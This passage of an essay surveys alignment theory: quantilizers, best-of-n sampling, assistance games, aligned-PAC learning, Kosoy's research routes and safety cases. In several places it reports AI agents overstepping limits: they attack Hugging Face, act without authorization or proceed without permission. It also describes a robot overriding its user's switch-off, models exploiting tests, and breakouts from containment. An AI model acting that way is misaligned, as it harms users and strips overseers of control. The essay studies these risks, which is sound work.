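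With q = 0.01, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 100, even for harms the designers did not foresee. If the trusted distribution leads to disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score.

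The main assumption is that the trusted distribution is safe enough for this increase to be acceptable. The limit also applies to each action separately. Over 10,000 actions, the trusted distribution in the example has about a 1 percent chance of at least one disaster, and the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 63 percent.

Engineers widely use best-of-n sampling, a method similar to quantilization, to get better answers. They draw n answers from a language model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, so its probability is at most n times what it was in the original model. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit. With n = 100, the chosen answer scores higher than 99.0 percent of the model's answers on average, compared with 99.5 percent for the quantilizer.

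WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, used the best of 64 answers. Human judges preferred its answers to human-written ones 56 percent of the time. Best-of-n sampling did not come from Taylor's theorem, but the cap still holds if the n answers are independent draws. Whether the cap makes the system safe depends on the original model, which may be less trustworthy than Taylor's human worker. The cap does not ensure good answers either. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the large reward model's score could also fall under best-of-n sampling once n was high enough.

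### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the machine has to learn what its score should be, rather than being given one as a quantilizer is. A person and a machine act together and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 and proved that the best joint strategy can be found by solving a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information.

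A related result gives conditions under which a robot would let its user switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth 3 to the user and a 30 percent chance of being worth −5. Going ahead is worth 0.6 on average. If the robot waits and the user stops the plan whenever it is bad, the average is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the user can tell whether the plan is bad and the robot cannot.

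Whether the robot does better by waiting for the user's decision depends on how reliable the user is and how uncertain the robot is. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 2.1 − 3.6e, which is better than going ahead only if e is below 42 percent. If the robot is 99 percent sure that its plan is good, the limit drops to 1.7 percent, so a mistakenly confident robot would override a user who is nearly always right.

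Nayebi studied how many messages a person and a machine need to exchange before their estimates of a goal agree. For one task, the number is at most of order D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible task states, ε is the allowed disagreement and δ is the allowed chance of failure. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000, but D is more than a billion for a task with 30 yes-or-no features.

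Assistants can still be useful without agreeing with the user that closely. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published AssistanceZero, which extends AlphaZero with a network that predicts the user's actions and the reward. They tested it in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps someone build a structure without being told which of more than 10^400 possible designs the person has in mind. AssistanceZero did better than imitation learning and standard reinforcement learning, and people in a study needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help.

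The 2016 theorem inspired this system but does not cover it, because the system's learned network and limited search only approximate the best strategy. Building with blocks is also a forgiving test, because a user can easily remove a misplaced block and the game gives the assistant no reason to resist correction.

### Aligned-PAC learning

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) applies PAC learning directly to alignment. It starts from the observation that one training objective rarely captures everything its designers want. For instance, a self-driving car trained to imitate people can improve its average score on ordinary roads while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards.

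Aligned-PAC learning replaces the single objective with a large collection of requirements, called proxies. Each proxy has its own error measure, distribution of cases and limit on acceptable error. Both the examples and the proxies are sampled, and the question is how well the system will do on new proxies.

One theorem gives a simple test for a finished system. Evaluators draw requirements at random, check each on a few fresh cases, and accept the system only if it passes them all. With 185 requirements and 35 cases for each, or 6,475 cases in all, a system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5 percent of requirements has at most a 1 percent chance of passing. This guarantee can hold in practice because the evaluators draw the requirements and cases themselves. However, if the developers use the results to change the system, they need a new sample to test it again.

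Another theorem covers proxy-boosting, which trains a series of models and, after each one, gives more weight to the requirements that model violated, much as AdaBoost does with misclassified examples. The final system picks one of the models at random each time it is used. The proof assumes that a single model could meet every requirement with room to spare and that training reliably finds a good model for any set of weights. Even then, the theorem requires about 29,500 models for 100 requirements, a safety margin of 0.1 and 99 percent confidence.

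Proxy-boosting's theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it also meets new ones. Their test measures performance on new requirements, but only those the chosen distribution can produce. If that distribution omits requirements about cyclists at night, a car could pass every test and still hit a cyclist in the dark.

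## Whether alignment theory can follow the same path

Apart from the cap on best-of-n sampling, none of these alignment theorems yet covers a widely used system. The same was true of boosting in 1990 and differential privacy in 2006, so this alone doesn't settle whether any of them will. Kosoy has described how she thinks theory could come to cover such systems, and the nine historical cases give some idea of what to expect.

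### Kosoy's three routes

In an interview with Petillo around the end of 2023, Kosoy named three ways a mathematical theory of agents could make real systems safer.

One option is to combine alignment theory with a theory of deep learning. Researchers could then prove that a system built from neural networks is safe, or at least argue for its safety from well-supported conjectures, as cryptographers do. But nobody has a full theory of deep learning. Some theorems show that learning can be infeasible on arbitrary data even when a network could represent the right answer exactly. Since networks do well on text, sound and images, real data must have some property that makes learning feasible. Kosoy guesses that this property is related to how things in the world are made of parts.

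The closest precedent is Thompson sampling, which Microsoft was using before theorists proved a good regret bound for it. At the time, the proofs covered simple bandits, not the click model Microsoft used in Bing. Alignment theory often lacks a proof about training. In its learning theory agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks whether some learning rate could guarantee that debate training ends in honesty.

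Kosoy's next route is to invent algorithms that replace deep learning and come with proofs. Support vector machines once played a similar role, until deep networks overtook them on large data sets. A less drastic version could follow differential privacy, where DP-SGD keeps the network and its privacy guarantee holds even if no one understands how the network works.

The remaining route is analogy. Researchers would first find simple algorithms that they can show to be aligned, then build practical ones that resemble them. Kosoy's example is deep Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves one estimate part of the way towards

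reward + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state).

In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning's table of estimated action values converges to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof does not cover DeepMind's deep Q-learning, which replaced the table with a neural network and learned to play dozens of Atari games.

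Without the table, a program's estimates can grow without limit. Suppose it stores one number w, and uses w as its estimate for one state and 2w for the next. All rewards are zero, so w should be zero. If γ is 0.99 and the program learns only from moves from the first state to the second, the target for the first state is 1.98w. If each update moves w a tenth of the way to the target, w grows by 9.8 percent every time, and after 100 updates it is about 11,500 times its starting value. DeepMind's engineers reduced this danger by training on randomly chosen past moves and by calculating the targets from an older copy of the network. This worked well on Atari games, but it did not restore the proof.

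Most of the nine cases followed a similar route. Adam, PPO and the Atari bonus, for example, each imitate an algorithm that has a proof, but the proof does not cover the imitation.

### The case for theory

Kosoy mainly argues that nobody can safely extrapolate a trend without a theory of what causes it. An AI system's behavior may change abruptly beyond the range people have measured, or developers may switch to algorithms that behave differently. She contrasts this with climate change, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so forecasts don't rely on correlation alone. She thinks people in AI have only correlations, without a theory to explain them.

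She also points out that algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study dangerous ones without building them. She wants experiments as well, but thinks theory is further behind.

Privacy offers the best historical support for the view that theory can warn of problems before they appear in practice. Dinur and Nissim's theorem showed that private data could be reconstructed from published statistics 14 years before the Census Bureau concluded that its older methods would not be enough. Extrapolating from theory has also failed, though. Capacity bounds suggested that AdaBoost would start to overfit as it added rules, but its test error kept falling. Those bounds were too cautious, which is the better kind of error for alignment. Adam's false theorem erred the other way, by guaranteeing convergence in cases where the algorithm can fail to converge.

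Her plan also needs time. In the interview she expected AI to take multiple decades to become a threat to humanity's existence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported her work, had already turned to policy because its leaders thought there was too little time for theory. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. If he is right, a full theory of deep learning will probably come too late unless AI systems do much of the mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's help with Kosoy and Pathak's bandit bound is a small sign that they might.

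### Losing the guarantee

A sceptic could read the same history as showing that engineers usually kept an algorithm's form but lost its theoretical guarantee. This hardly mattered for PPO, because anyone could see whether the simulated robot walked. It would matter much more in alignment, where the guarantee is the main reason for using the theory.

Ordinary use doesn't reveal whether a system is aligned, just as it doesn't reveal whether a database is private, whereas anyone can see whether a robot walks. The DP-SGD variant with the false privacy claim trained its models as well as before. Similarly, an alignment method whose theorem no longer applied to the deployed version could produce helpful, polite systems that fail only in the rare situation the theorem was about.

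### Learning from failures

Companies could tolerate bad theory in the nine cases because they soon noticed when something worked poorly. For example, a test that splits about 13,500 visitors equally between the two headlines with click rates of 5 and 4 percent will detect the difference four times out of five. Yahoo's ad system had that many page visits in about an hour.

Suppose a system takes a disastrous action once in a million actions. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than this, testers need about three million actions without a disaster, under the same conditions as real use. If a disaster would be irreparable, they also cannot keep running the system until one happens.

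*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes that the agent observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. An action with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe therefore looks the same as a safe action 999 times out of 1,000.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn in the standard online model, the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The mentor's answers replace the missing signal, so the result is useful only with a good mentor, and there may not be one for tasks that no person understands.

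Not every alignment failure is a catastrophe, however, and smaller ones do provide feedback. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that staff discovered while using a long-running model. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It reports that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. Ad systems improved through much the same loop.

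Kosoy doubted that this loop would help with the worst risks. She expected the obvious warning signs, such as AI systems breaking out of their confinement and hacking computers, to appear only when it was almost too late. Some have since appeared. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Either Kosoy was wrong about when such signs would come, or much less time remains than she thought. In either case, OpenAI responded to the incidents by tightening its controls before it resumed training on 1 October.

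### Average error and single errors

Even a theorem that still holds in deployment may bound the wrong quantity. According to the Institute's agenda, training a system continuously on the cases it encounters gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors can still occur. Similarly, the theorem for prover-estimator debate establishes honesty only in a fraction 1 − ε of cases.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the system makes 10,000 independent decisions. About ten will be dishonest, and the chance that none are is about one in 22,000. For a 99 percent chance of no dishonest decisions, ε would have to be about one in a million. The system would also satisfy the theorem if all its errors fell in the 0.1 percent of cases where dishonesty would gain it the most.

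Regret bounds can also be too weak to rule out catastrophe. Suppose the loss in each round is the probability of a catastrophe. A regret of √T, which is excellent for a news site, would then allow 1,000 extra expected catastrophes over a million rounds. "Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help" therefore requires total regret, not just average regret, to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. If the agent's total risk over the run exceeds its mentor's by 0.01, it adds at most one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

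Differential privacy has less of this problem because its bound applies to every person in the database and every set of outputs, apart from the tiny allowance δ. That is one reason it suited a law that protects each respondent.

The Institute suggests several ways around the problem of single errors. Developers could check the system's proposed actions before it takes them, restrict what it can do when it may be wrong, or let it decline. The Institute also lists as an open problem finding a regret bound for worlds that contain traps and match none of the learner's hypotheses. Password guessing, the standard test, shows that a simple world can take impractically long to learn. A password of 40 binary digits takes only 40 bits to describe, but an agent needs about 550 billion guesses on average to find it.

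### The price of a guarantee

Competition gives developers a reason to drop any part of an alignment theorem that makes a system perform worse, as engineers dropped the conservative constants in most of the nine cases. VaultGemma, which keeps its privacy guarantee, is less accurate than an ordinary model of the same size.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company called for common standards partly because its September pause had hurt it competitively. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts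 the next piece of text. Pachocki, who had proposed such limits a week earlier, did not specify the first one or when it would apply.

If every developer had to meet the same standard, one that gave up some capability for a guarantee would no longer be at a disadvantage. But the proposal calls for evidence of monitoring, and developers may find easier ways to provide that than proving a theorem.

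### Safety cases

The Census Bureau adopted methods from privacy theory because the law forbids it to identify respondents. The closest equivalent to that legal requirement in alignment is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

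A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A theorem could be evidence for one of the smaller claims, for example that best-of-64 sampling never makes an answer more than 64 times as likely as it was in the original model. The developer would also have to show that the theorem's assumptions hold, which engineers were not asked to do when they began using Adam on neural networks.

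OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists proposed measures that include reviewing training data, penalizing models that exploit their tests, isolating models from outside systems, keeping records that nobody can alter, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor raises an alarm. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, and none of these measures depends on a theorem about alignment.

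The review process may matter more for theory. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, says that someone from another team must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run, and auditors get enough access to check the argument. Such a reviewer could notice that a theorem assumes convex losses when the network's losses aren't convex. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and its stricter requirements were slowing model releases.

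In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines as far better than current practice, but he did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about the habit of listing known risks. He also wanted developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if something stopped it, which would give them more failures to learn from.

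Companies already produce some of this paperwork in response to law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither the act nor the code requires a mathematical guarantee. OpenAI also wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*), which could formally recognize proofs as evidence or leave them out.

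Regulators would first need to know what a proof should establish. Differential privacy had provided a precise definition of privacy for more than ten years when the Census Bureau began looking for a better method. Alignment has no agreed equivalent, though Kosoy hopes her theory will supply one. Without one, an auditor can look for holes in a developer's containment, as the evaluators METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI in October, but cannot check the system against a numerical standard.

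Political demand can also disappear. The Department of Commerce banned statistical noise in June 2026 even though nobody had found a mistake in the privacy proof. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, but the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections may lead to new attempts to pass safety rules.

### Inspiration without a guarantee

One reply to the sceptics is that a theorem can help people improve a system it does not cover. Kosoy claims no more than this for the route by analogy. For example, debate training kept Google's judge model reliable for longer, even though the 2018 theorem did not apply to the game the models played.

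Such a method can also serve as one safeguard among several. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. If the same trick defeats them all, one in 100 does. A capable system that searches for gaps makes the second figure more realistic, and tests on ordinary tasks cannot show which figure is closer to the true rate.

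Theory may be most useful for the rough lessons that Langford valued. Plaut and colleagues' theorem does not cover a coding agent built on a language model, but it gives a reason why an agent that can do irreparable damage must sometimes ask for help. Engineers have reached the same conclusion from experience. According to thezvi, one of OpenAI's two reasons for cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was that it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.
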